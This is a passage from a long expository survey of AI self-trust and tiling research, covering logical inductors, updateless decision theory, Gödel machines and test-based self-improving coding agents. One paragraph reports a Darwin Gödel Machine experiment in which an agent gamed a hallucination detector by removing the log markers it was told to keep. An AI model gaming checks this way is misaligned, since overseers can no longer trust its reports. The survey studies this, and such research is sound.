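This removes an obstacle, but it gives a parent no reason to trust a successor. A sensible agent should not accept the statement that Löb's theorem used to block, "if Q has probability at least 90%, then Q", for every Q. In a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. An agent that knew this and accepted the statement for every ticket would conclude that all hundred lose. Agents that have degrees of belief must also trust each other by degrees. Supposing that a successor will give Q a probability of 90%, the parent should now consider Q about 90% likely. To say when an agent can believe this about its own later reasoning, researchers needed a theory of how an agent's beliefs about mathematics change as it thinks for longer.

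### A market in mathematical statements

Probability theory normally assumes that a reasoner has already worked out every logical consequence of its beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2, although a person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give it a probability of 10%. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a way to assign reasonable probabilities to such statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

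"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day, written Pₙ(φ). A slow but reliable process outputs theorems. For example, by day n it might have output every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

The traders are programs that take the prices as input and output what to buy and sell. Each trader's running time on day n must stay within a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some fixed limit. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some combination of true and false sentences that the theorems announced so far do not rule out.

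Suppose the market always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited amount before the proof appears and then gains 50 cents a day forever. Traders can also profit from shares in sentences that are never proved. If "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for building one. On day n, the algorithm combines a growing number of traders, with limits on their losses, into a single large trader. It then searches for prices at which that day's trades can earn the large trader at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, so the large trader's total profit never reaches $1.

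Such prices exist because the traders' responses must vary continuously with the price. Consider a sentence equivalent to "my price today is below 50 cents". If a trader could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above, it would trade at every price. If its response is continuous, there is a price in between at which it does neither. For a sequence of sentences equivalent to "my price on day n is below 30 cents", the prices approach 30 cents, so logical inductors handle the 30% statement much as the 2013 system does. But a computer can work out the prices for any given day. This is consistent with the argument against computing P, because on any given day a logical inductor may still be wrong about some theorems, and it becomes certain of all of them only in the limit.

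A proof-based agent that uses a consistent theory can trust only weaker theories, but a logical inductor that learns only PA's theorems can come to rely on PA itself, and on stronger theories such as ZFC, through experience. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. If ZFC is consistent, the same is true for ZFC.

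Garrabrant and colleagues point out that simply assuming every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction would have the same effect. Logical inductors do better because they also learn to distrust inconsistent theories long before a contradiction turns up. Even so, the probability they assign to PA being consistent in general settles strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes that statement.

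### What the self-trust theorem guarantees

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, write that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". The precise theorem is more limited than this phrase suggests. It concerns a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write out quickly, a threshold pₙ for each, and a later day, f(n), on which the inductor will reconsider φₙ. As n grows,

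Eₙ(φₙ × Iₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ).

Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Iₙ depends on the price of φₙ on day f(n). It is 0 if that price is pₙ or less, 1 if it is clearly higher than pₙ, and between 0 and 1 if it is only just higher. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side is smaller than the right shrinks to zero as n grows.

Informally, dividing both sides by Eₙ(Iₙ) shows that the inductor's current probability for φₙ, given that it will later consider φₙ more than 95% likely, is at least about 95%, even if it currently thinks φₙ is probably false. This corresponds to the soundness schema, with degrees of belief in place of proof.

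The gradual threshold avoids a paradox. Let φₙ be equivalent to "the inductor's price for φₙ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the inductor supposes that this price will be 50 cents or more, it should conclude that φₙ is false and so disagree with its future self. With a gradual threshold, a price just above 50 cents gets almost no weight, and the theorem remains true.

Self-trust can also be uninformative about rare events. If the probability that the later price will exceed the threshold shrinks to zero, both sides of the inequality shrink to zero too, whatever the inductor believes conditional on that event. A parent that rarely builds successors might therefore get no guarantee about the cases that matter most.

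The theorem also guarantees nothing about any particular day. The inductor's beliefs about φ₁₀₀₀ may be badly wrong, as long as the errors disappear eventually, and no general method can compute how long that will take. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds" and do not intend the algorithm for practical use. An agent about to make one irreversible change to its code needs to know whether its judgement is already good enough, and it can't learn this from a guarantee of self-trust that holds only in the limit.

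### Tiling for a fixed number of steps

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. One restricted tiling theorem is about an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose action 0 or 1 on every turn, forever. The agent's utility depends on the whole sequence of choices, though actions further in the future make less and less difference. On each turn, the agent uses the inductor to estimate the utility of both actions and takes the one with the higher estimate.

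Suppose the agent could let another program, B, choose its next few actions. B is fast and produces its choices without looking at the world or at the agent's beliefs. The theorem is that, for any fixed number of steps, the agent eventually expects no gain from handing over to B. (The theorem rescales utility at each turn, since otherwise the gain would become negligible simply because later actions matter less.)

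The proof begins with a single step, where the agent picks the action it considers best and so expects to do at least as well as B. For two steps, the agent imagines that B has made the first choice and considers what it would then believe. Its future self would also rather choose for itself than let B choose again. A logical inductor's present expectation approaches what it expects to expect later, so the agent can adopt its future self's preference now. Repeating this argument extends the proof to the fixed number of steps.

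The argument depends on the strong assumption that the agent's expected utility for "I do whatever I choose" approaches its expected utility for the specific action it chooses, even if some other program chose the last few actions. For a ten-step handover, the estimates must converge for all 1,024 possible recent histories, at a rate that a fast program can bound.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* describes a case where the assumption fails. An agent plays matching pennies against a perfect predictor and always loses, but after each round it works out that the other choice would have won. It comes to expect a payoff of 0.5 from heads and 0.5 from tails, but 0 from "whatever I choose". The agent then has a good reason to become a different agent, because its environment punishes whatever it does.

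The theorem also falls well short of what a parent needs. As its expositor notes, the agent trusts its own choices over B's only because it can work out what B will do. If B's choices depended on the world or on the inductor's future prices, the agent could not predict them and the proof would fail. A more capable successor would be even harder to predict. So the theorem does not satisfy the Vingean principle, and only explains why an agent would keep choosing for itself instead of following a simpler program.

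Other difficulties come from how an inductor learns. It considers all mathematical sentences and doesn't prioritize those about its own situation, so in the theorem the traders get a record of the agent's past actions to help them find the relevant ones. If the agent later forgets part of that record, its future opinions may be a poor guide for its present self. The agent also gets no feedback on actions it never takes. This is a particular problem for changes to its own code, since it can't learn how a rewrite would turn out without making it.

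Long chains of trust are harder still, because in the theorem every extra step adds more estimates that have to be nearly right. For a fixed number of steps, they all become accurate eventually, but if the number keeps growing, there may never be a time when all of them are accurate enough. The expositor compares the agent to someone who wants to swim to a distant island that keeps receding. The swimmer is sure that steady swimming would reach the island, but is slightly unsure at each stroke of wanting to carry on. Over a long enough swim, these doubts can make it better to stay on land.

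*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tries to avoid long chains by looking only one step ahead. At each turn the agent chooses an action and a successor, and the aim is to show that an agent that maximises expected utility will always choose a successor that does the same. The argument makes four assumptions:

- "Whatever I choose" has the same expected utility as the specific choice.
- The environment responds to what the agent does, not to how the agent decides.
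- The agent can work out what any rival program would do next and copy it.
- The agent trusts its future estimates, even on the supposition that it will take a particular action.

The post uses an example to explain why an agent may need to copy another program. The agent wants to perform a "hamster dance" but isn't sure of the steps, which another program knows. If the agent can find out that program's next move, it can make the move itself and keep its own way of deciding. Otherwise, it may do better to turn itself into the other program.

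Under these assumptions, trust continues through any number of successors. But the proof fails if the agent sometimes acts at random to learn. Without such experiments, its beliefs about actions it never takes can become nonsense, as in the $5 example. A commenter also challenged the assumption about future estimates, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true sentences. The author replied that the proof needs this trust only for questions the agent will have settled by the next turn, but later became less confident that inductors have it in all such cases. The proof also requires exact equalities, which logical inductors reach only in the limit, so the swimmer's problem of small doubts at every step remains unsolved.

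## Agents that maximise expected utility and do not want to change themselves

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if, given the chance to modify it, the first agent would not prefer to do so. The two can be the same machine at different times, and trust is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications. An agent can trust its successor in this sense while doubting the successor's conclusions, because it may have no better option than to leave the successor alone. Since the agent only compares expected utilities, it never has to prove that whatever its successor concludes is true, which is the step that Löb's theorem blocks.

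The definition covers more than self-modification. If the first agent is a person and the second is an AI system, the question is whether the person would have reason to wish the system had been built differently. If the roles are reversed, the question is whether the AI would want to interfere with someone trying to shut it down.

### Deciding as if in advance

Agents that follow either of the two best-known decision theories do not always trust themselves in this sense. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory judges it by what it would be evidence of. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10, so an agent that follows either theory refuses. But before the toss, a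 policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so the same agent would choose to become one that pays if it could change itself then.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, removes this conflict. A UDT agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face, so it pays the $10 and has no reason to change itself. The first version, UDT 1.0, chooses the best response to its current observation alone, but calculates each response's expected utility from its original beliefs. *Updateless Decision Theory* says that UDT 1.0 "simply drops the observations" from that calculation. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation.

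However, an agent that does not want to change itself can still have poor judgement. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which a rogue researcher has obtained an agent's original source code and is deciding whether to release a virus and demand money. The agent still has time to rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay. If its original code showed that it would do this, the researcher would not release the virus. But an agent that follows causal decision theory reasons that the researcher already has the code, so nothing the agent does now can affect what the researcher concludes from it. The agent sees no reason to rewrite itself, so it trusts its later self by the preference-based definition, yet it ends up paying the researcher.

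### One calculation for everything

For their first theorem, Demski and colleagues treat a self-modifying action as one that overwrites other entries in the agent's policy. For example, a robot might use a soldering iron to change how it will respond to some later observation. Each such action has a lookalike that nobody outside can tell apart from it. In this example, the robot only pretends to use the soldering iron.

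The effective version of a policy replaces every self-modifying action with its lookalike and writes the changed responses directly into the list. For example, a policy might be to rewire yourself on Monday so that you refuse bribes, and to accept a bribe on Tuesday. Its effective version is to perform the lookalike of rewiring on Monday and to refuse the bribe on Tuesday. The paper assumes that this process always ends with one definite policy.

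It also assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective version. It would be fair to penalise an agent for walking east, because it could walk somewhere else, but unfair to penalise it for being written in C++. Theorem 1 is that, given fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy that includes a self-modifying action, and call its effective version E.
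2. E contains no self-modification, so the effective version of E is E itself.
3. The original policy and E therefore have the same effective version.
4. By fairness, they have the same expected utility.
5. So whatever a self-modifying policy can achieve, some policy without self-modification achieves too.

The theorem allows ties, so the agent may be indifferent between changing itself and staying the same. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result for a different kind of agent, which modifies itself only for a strict gain, on the grounds that a change without one is not worth the effort.

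Some assumption like fairness is unavoidable, because a world could penalise agents that do not modify themselves. Earlier work made a closely related assumption. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about the world depend on its modifications, which is reasonable if nothing outside the agent can respond to its internals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) makes the same assumption for agents that reason imperfectly.

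But outsiders can sometimes check whether an agent has modified itself. Suppose a customer can't predict an agent's behaviour, but will pay extra for one with a tamper-proof lock that stops it from breaking a contract. An agent that would have kept the contract anyway behaves the same with or without the lock, but it can't earn the extra money just by behaving like a locked agent, because the customer checks for the lock.

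Demski and colleagues object to Theorem 1 for a different reason. It doesn't really involve trust, because UDT 1.1 settles every response in a single calculation and leaves no later decision for the agent to rely on. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, notes that an agent that remembers the best policy never needs to calculate another expected utility. A powerful agent could not work this way in practice, because it would have to decide in advance what to do in every situation it might meet. UDT 1.0 fits the Vingean principle better because it chooses each response separately and can be uncertain about the others.

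### Two buttons

Choosing separately has a drawback, which Dai discovered in 2010. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button. You then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second time, and ask it to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. The agent understands the procedure and the payoffs throughout.

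Green is obviously the better plan. But UDT 1.0 considers only one press at a time, and what it does depends on its beliefs about the other press. If it gives probability q to the other press being green, then green is worth $10 × q and red is worth $5 × (1 − q). When q is below 1/3, red looks better, so the agent presses red and misses the $10. (The problem arises only because you told it which press was which. If the two occasions looked identical, it would be choosing one response for both, and it would choose green.)

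An agent in this position has a good reason to modify itself. Suppose on its first turn it could also choose to press green and rewire itself to press green the second time. This option is worth $10, more than it expects from pressing either button alone. UDT 1.0 therefore does not tile in general, because an agent using it would prefer to be more like UDT 1.1.

Theorem 2 rules this problem out by assuming Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then in every situation its action also looks at least as good to the agent as the one the agent would actually take. The button-presser with q below 1/3 violates this assumption, since the all-green policy is better overall but green looks worse than red on each press.

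Given fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did in some situation. Its policy would include that action, and by fairness the effective version of the policy would be just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the ordinary action that the effective version takes in this situation would look at least as good as the self-modification, which contradicts the strict preference.

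Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying too. The agent's trust comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good" and has little to do with how it decides. The proof uses Policy Coordination only to compare the agent's policy with its effective version, which behaves identically. For that pair, Policy Coordination is hardly a weaker claim than the conclusion.

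### An agent that reasons about its own rule

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion from five other assumptions, which require the agent to think about how it will decide. The assumptions concern two situations, called "now" and "later" here, although the formal version has no explicit notion of time.

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action fixes exactly one response in another situation, and that response can't be a further self-modification.
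- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as its lookalike would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will decide by UDT 1.0, though it may have no idea what it will decide.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response UDT 1.0 picks for later is also the one in the best joint plan for now and later.
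- Faith in Joint Argmax: "argmax" means the option with the highest value. The agent expects at least as much from doing its best action now and "whatever the best joint plan contains" later as it expects from the best joint plan with both actions spelled out.

Suppose that the agent could take a self-modifying action now, which would force some response later. The proof compares this with the agent's best ordinary action, meaning the best one that doesn't modify it:

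1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the self-modifying action is worth the same as its lookalike now together with the forced response later.
2. That combination is one possible joint plan, so it is worth no more than the best one.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best joint plan is worth no more than the best ordinary action now together with "whatever the best joint plan contains" later.
4. By Action Coordination, "whatever the best joint plan contains" is the same as "whatever UDT 1.0 picks".
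5. The agent already knows that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 picks, so supposing this adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action now.

So the self-modifying action is no better than the best ordinary one.

Action Coordination assumes that the agent avoids traps like the two buttons, but it is milder than it might look. An agent that thinks its other press is more than 1/3 likely to be green satisfies it, because it would choose green when considering either press separately. An earlier version of the theorem, which the paper keeps in an appendix, required that learning about one choice never change which action is best for the other. No agent meets that requirement with the buttons, because anyone who learns that the other press was red should press red. The requirement would also rule out much ordinary planning, such as booking a hotel in the city you have a ticket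 to.

### Derived or assumed

Theorem 3 does derive part of the agent's self-trust. Starting from a description of its own rule, the agent ends up not wanting to override the rule's output, even though it hasn't worked out what that output will be. The agent also doesn't have to move to a weaker theory with each decision, as it does with the stacked theories, because the theorem applies in the same way in every situation.

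But line 3 of the proof fills much of the role that the soundness schema was meant to fill for a proof-based parent. It lets the agent infer "this will be as good as anything I could choose for it now" from "my later self will judge this best". Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding step for the proof-based parent. The expected-utility maximiser can take this step because Demski and colleagues assume it.

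Demski and colleagues admit that their assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, is strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Suppose an agent's best move is a particular knight move, which it would rate at a 90% chance of winning. Before working this out, it might expect only an 80% chance from "whichever move I end up rating highest". It would then prefer to force the knight move in advance, even though it would have chosen the same move later. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the agent to expect at least 90% from its unknown choice. An agent that had already worked out its later choice would meet this requirement automatically, but then it would not need to trust anyone. For this reason, they call the assumption "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* makes a very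 similar assumption about "whatever I choose".

The theorem also uses only the agent's own beliefs. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs or a harmful goal can satisfy all five assumptions and be just as content to stay as it is. The theorem's guarantee is weaker than the assurance about outcomes that the 2013 parent wanted.

Fine-Grained Fairness can also fail, because it treats a choice forced in advance as equivalent to the same choice made later. The difference may matter to an agent that treats its choices as evidence about what others will do. A person's decision to program an AI to cooperate is evidence about what other people will do. If the AI makes the same choice a thousand years later, after far more thought, its choice is better evidence about what other advanced AIs will do.

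The limit on self-modification is severe, because a real rewrite of an agent's code would change its responses in countless situations, not just one. Demski and colleagues expect that the limit can be loosened considerably but not removed, at least for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because there is never a time when all the consequences are known.

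Self-reference also remains a problem, because the agent has expectations about the results of its own expectations. The paper does not construct a set of beliefs that includes such expectations and satisfies the other assumptions. It suggests using the 2013 reflection principle, whose probabilities no program can compute. The paper describes its theorems as mathematical sketches.

### When the original beliefs are poor

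Demski and colleagues would like to use a logical inductor, which a computer can run. But UDT relies on the agent's original beliefs, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. The commitments the agent would have made at that stage are therefore close to arbitrary.

A variation on the coin example suggests what should happen instead. Suppose the coin is biased, with every bias equally likely, and you see some practice tosses first. If the predictor bases its $100 payment on what you would do after those particular tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay unless heads is more than 10/11 likely. If it bases the payment on how likely you would be to pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen, the best policy is to ignore the tosses and always pay. UDT 1.1 gets both cases right from the same original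 beliefs, because it behaves as if it had learned from the tosses only when that is useful.

Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, so that poor early beliefs do little harm. It is hard to say what the agent has observed when it has only thought for longer, so they propose to count its entire list of beliefs as the observation. But a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences on any day, and a sentence that lists all of tomorrow's probabilities is much longer than any of them. An unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat, described in an appendix to the paper, assigns probabilities to these long sentences so that each day's new probabilities can count as an ordinary update. However, its conditions are too weak, because they allow an inductor to be certain that tomorrow's probabilities will be the same as today's.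 Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further conditions would allow a tiling theorem that is more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic".

In *Coherent Care*, an essay from February 2026, Demski defends UDT but counts its need for original beliefs as a drawback. Causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's beliefs at the time of the decision. UDT also needs the agent's original beliefs, and it is unclear what a real agent's should include, such as which mathematical truths.

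### Why Demski gave up on proof

Demski explained the change of approach in late 2024, in the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join his work on tiling. He had "lost interest in the Löbian approach" because probabilistic results seemed likely to be strong enough, and their solutions looked much less suspicious. He also thinks that maximising expected value better describes how agents behave. He would rather have researchers prove safety properties of the whole system than have an agent prove that every action is safe. The researchers would also show that these properties tile under reasonable assumptions, and check what happens when the assumptions are not quite true.

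The complaint about suspicious solutions seems fair, since Herreshoff's agents believe that set theory is inconsistent. But *Understanding Trust* also makes suspicious assumptions, and it does not yet give the assurance about outcomes that made proof attractive. Its main advantage is that its assumptions are about an agent's confidence in its own judgement. That confidence can be roughly right, whereas a consistent theory either proves its soundness schema or doesn't.

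Demski still expects reasoning in the style of Löb's theorem to matter for cooperation between agents, but he hopes to use Payor's lemma there instead of Löb's theorem itself. By this lemma, if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ. Its proof uses only D1 and D2 and needs no self-referential sentence.

Abram Demski's later work has moved towards less idealised agents. *Communication & Trust*, a follow-up paper that he describes in *Understanding Trust Project Update*, drops the separate class of self-modifying actions that always work. Instead, any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which is closer to a physical machine's situation. According to his profile from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, he has since "de-prioritized" perfecting decision theory. He now wants to model human scientific progress as one logical inductor and AI progress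 as another, and to ask when the first should trust the second.

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* questioned whether so much generality was necessary, arguing that research on the Löbian obstacle matters for an AI that can rewrite every part of itself but adds a lot of difficulty. The commenter suggested that it might be easier to show that a system will turn out well if its learning algorithm has a "fixed meta level", a top layer that never changes, while everything below it can become very powerful. The commenter thought current deep learning already works roughly like that. The fixed program M, from the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2011 talk, was a similar idea.

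Demski asked how anyone would become confident that such a system was not rewriting itself more fully. Without knowing what algorithm the system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. Knowing what the system eventually converges to would not be enough, because an interesting learning system would take too long to converge. The commenter replied that a good enough argument about the whole system would also show that its parts were contained, but doubted that people could find a way to train such a system within two decades.

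An agent with a fixed top layer never has to justify approving a replacement for that layer. But this design has the same weakness as the split rule, because a learned system that can write and run new programs could build a successor outside the layer.

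## Coding agents that rewrite themselves and accept changes by test

Some recent coding agents rewrite most of their own code, while a program they cannot change tests each new version. That program is a fixed top layer much like the one the commenter suggested. The agents are named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which has no such layer and can rewrite any of its software.

### A machine that waits for a proof

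*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One part acts on the world, perhaps by an ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms about the machine's hardware, its initial code, its environment and the quantity it should maximise, such as its expected total reward over the rest of its life. It generates candidate programs and proofs until it proves that switching to a particular program now has higher expected utility than keeping the current code. The machine then runs that program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

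If the machine leaves its code alone, the search continues, so the comparison includes every better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber derives a Global Optimality Theorem from this: if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is better than waiting for another. He adds that one proof covers the first rewrite and all the later ones that follow from it, because their effects count towards the first rewrite's utility.

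Yudkowsky and Herreshoff doubted the claim of global optimality in their 2013 paper. The theorem assumes only that the machine's theory is consistent, and a machine with a consistent but unsound theory might prove that the wrong rewrite is best. Even with a sound theory, the theorem covers only the rewrites that the machine can prove worthwhile, and the Löbian obstacle limits which rewrites those are. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worthwhile. But the machine could not justify even that change by arguing that whatever the faster searcher proves is true.

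Programmers routinely adopt changes after testing them, without proof that they are improvements. This counts against Schmidhuber's defence of the Gödel machine, which must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. He accepts that limit because without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

### An archive of tested agents

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply the same method to an agent that edits its own code. They consider proof impossible in practice, because whether a new tool helps the agent depends on the task and on the language model using the tool. Their system instead tests each change on a coding benchmark.

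The first agent is deliberately simple. It consists of Python code that lets a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
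3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

(The numbers in step 3 are for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects.)

Keeping the weaker agents helped. A Gödel machine never makes a rewrite it expects to be harmful, but the ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench include two that scored below their parents. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. When they had the original agent write all the changes, progress soon levelled off.

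After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included viewing files by line, replacing short passages instead of whole files, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. They also helped when the agent ran on other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the first agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and a large amount of paid model use.

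In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce a fault in which the language model outputs false claims that it has used a tool. A detector looked for such claims using special markers in the agent's logs. One agent gamed this evaluation and got a high score by no longer logging the markers, despite instructions not to change them.

Löb's theorem does not block this loop, because no agent has to prove anything about its successor. The line of successors has no built-in end, and later agents need not be weaker. The system instead needs a score that measures what its designers think it measures. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself, because rewriting its own code is a coding task. They also keep the archive and the rule for choosing parents outside the agents' control, and leave letting agents change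 them to future work.

### A budget for mistakes

Yudkowsky worries that small risks add up over many rewrites. Statisticians address this kind of problem by allowing a smaller risk each time. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a rule for self-improvement based on this idea.

The user chooses the total risk of error to tolerate, such as 5%. Before each attempted update, the system sets aside a share of this risk, which is used up even if the attempt fails. It finalizes the new version before collecting fresh test data. It adopts the new version only if a version no better than the current one would have had at most the set-aside chance of passing. The chance of ever accepting a bad update is at most the sum of these shares, so it stays within the user's limit however many attempts there are.

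As with a proof checker, the proposer can be anything, and it can learn from all the earlier results. It cannot repeat the trick with the coin, because it has to commit to a new version before anyone has seen the data used to decide whether to accept it.

Suppose that each trial gives a score between 0 and 1, and that the current version's average score is already known. The system adopts a new version if its average over n fresh trials is at least 0.05 higher. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray by luck, a version that is no better passes with probability at most

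e^(−2n × 0.05²) = e^(−0.005n).

If the first update gets half of the 5% budget, this probability must be at most 2.5%, which takes about 738 trials. Each later update gets half of what is left. The tenth is allowed a risk of about 0.005% and needs about 1,986 trials. Each halving adds about 139 trials, so the hundredth update needs nearly 14,500.

The number of trials can grow more slowly under the same total budget. Wu and colleagues mention dividing the budget by k(k + 1) for the kth attempt, which still gives 2.5% to the first but leaves more for later ones. The hundredth update then needs about 2,444 trials. In practice, more are needed. Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many if the current version's average is unknown and the system has to compare the two versions trial by trial. A new version whose true advantage is exactly 0.05 would fail this test about half the time.

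The chains of stacked theories from 2013 always run out, but a positive budget can be halved forever. Trust can therefore continue through any number of successors, though each needs stronger evidence than the last. Wu and colleagues do not make this comparison themselves.

The rise is unavoidable for tests of this type. Wu and colleagues prove that, with yes-or-no trials, the system will accept only finitely many updates if every attempt has the same maximum number of trials. The parts of the budget eventually become too small to satisfy with that many trials. Their bound on the number of updates is far too large to predict when the updates would stop.

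### What the budget bought in practice

Wu and colleagues tested the error-budget rule on a program that estimates areas under curves, where each proposed update made the calculation finer or coarser. They ran 2,000 simulations of 40 proposals each. A rule that adopted any version that looked better on eight sampled tasks accepted at least one harmful update in 76.5% of the runs. With the error budget, no run accepted a harmful update, and the final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% without it, but the process took almost nine times as many evaluations. A simpler rule, with a 5% risk of error on each test and no overall budget, did just as well with slightly less work.

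In another simulation, with noisier scores, the budget prevented more mistakes but also blocked more progress. Between 3% and 4% of runs under the simpler rule accepted at least one update that brought no improvement, compared with at most 0.2% under the budget. But nearly all the mistakes that the budget prevented were updates with no effect. When the available improvements were small, runs under the budget accepted an average of only 0.32 useful updates, compared with 1.30 under the simpler rule.

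They also used the rule to train an image classifier. The first new version beat the old one by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 fresh draws from a pool of images, so the system adopted it and continued training it. The next version had looked 0.4 points better during development but did very slightly worse on the fresh draws, so the system kept its predecessor. This shows that the procedure works on a real model, but two decisions are too few to tell how often it errs over a long series.

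In a 2026 revision of the paper, Wu and colleagues stopped counting several earlier learning results as certified improvements. One was an average gain of 2.35 points over 25 runs on an image benchmark. The reported lower bound on the true gain was almost 80 points below zero, so the true effect could have been a large loss.

Even a certificate of improvement establishes much less than the 2013 parent required. The certificate covers the average score on one kind of trial, and a new version can raise that average while making a rare disaster more likely. It also depends on a protected layer that contains the test, the data and the record of the budget. Certifying a new version does not authorise a change to that layer, so the system cannot use its acceptance rule to approve a replacement for that rule.

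### When a better score stops meaning much

Fresh data is hard to get, so developers often test many versions on the same tasks, which can exaggerate the gains. In the Polyglot run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that the system used to compare agents, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was almost a third smaller on the full benchmark. This is probably because picking the highest scorer from a large group favours agents that happen to suit those 50 tasks.

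Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when a self-modifying agent can be sure that it will still learn from data. Their answer depends on how flexible the agent could become, which they measure by the VC dimension of the family of all prediction rules it could reach by modifying itself. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

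In one example, an agent sorts points on a line into two classes by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each point. A straight line can produce any labelling of two points, and a polynomial of degree 9 can produce any labelling of ten. If the agent can raise the degree without limit, it can get a perfect score on any finite set of points, even if the labels are random. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that the agent will classify a new point correctly.

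Wang, Dorchen and Jin's main theorem concerns a guarantee that, wherever the data comes from, enough examples will probably bring the agent's error close to the lowest possible within the family. They prove that this guarantee exists exactly when the VC dimension of the whole family is finite. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because the collection of all the programs an agent might become can have unlimited flexibility even though each fixed program has none.

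Proof does not help here, because the agents in this model make a change only if they can prove that it increases their utility on the evidence they already have. A correct proof of this kind may establish nothing about performance on new data.

A flexible agent may still do well on new data under the theorem. Large neural networks often do, even though worst-case theory of this kind gives no useful guarantee that they will. But if an agent becomes too flexible for the amount of data it has, its test scores alone cannot guarantee that it will do well.

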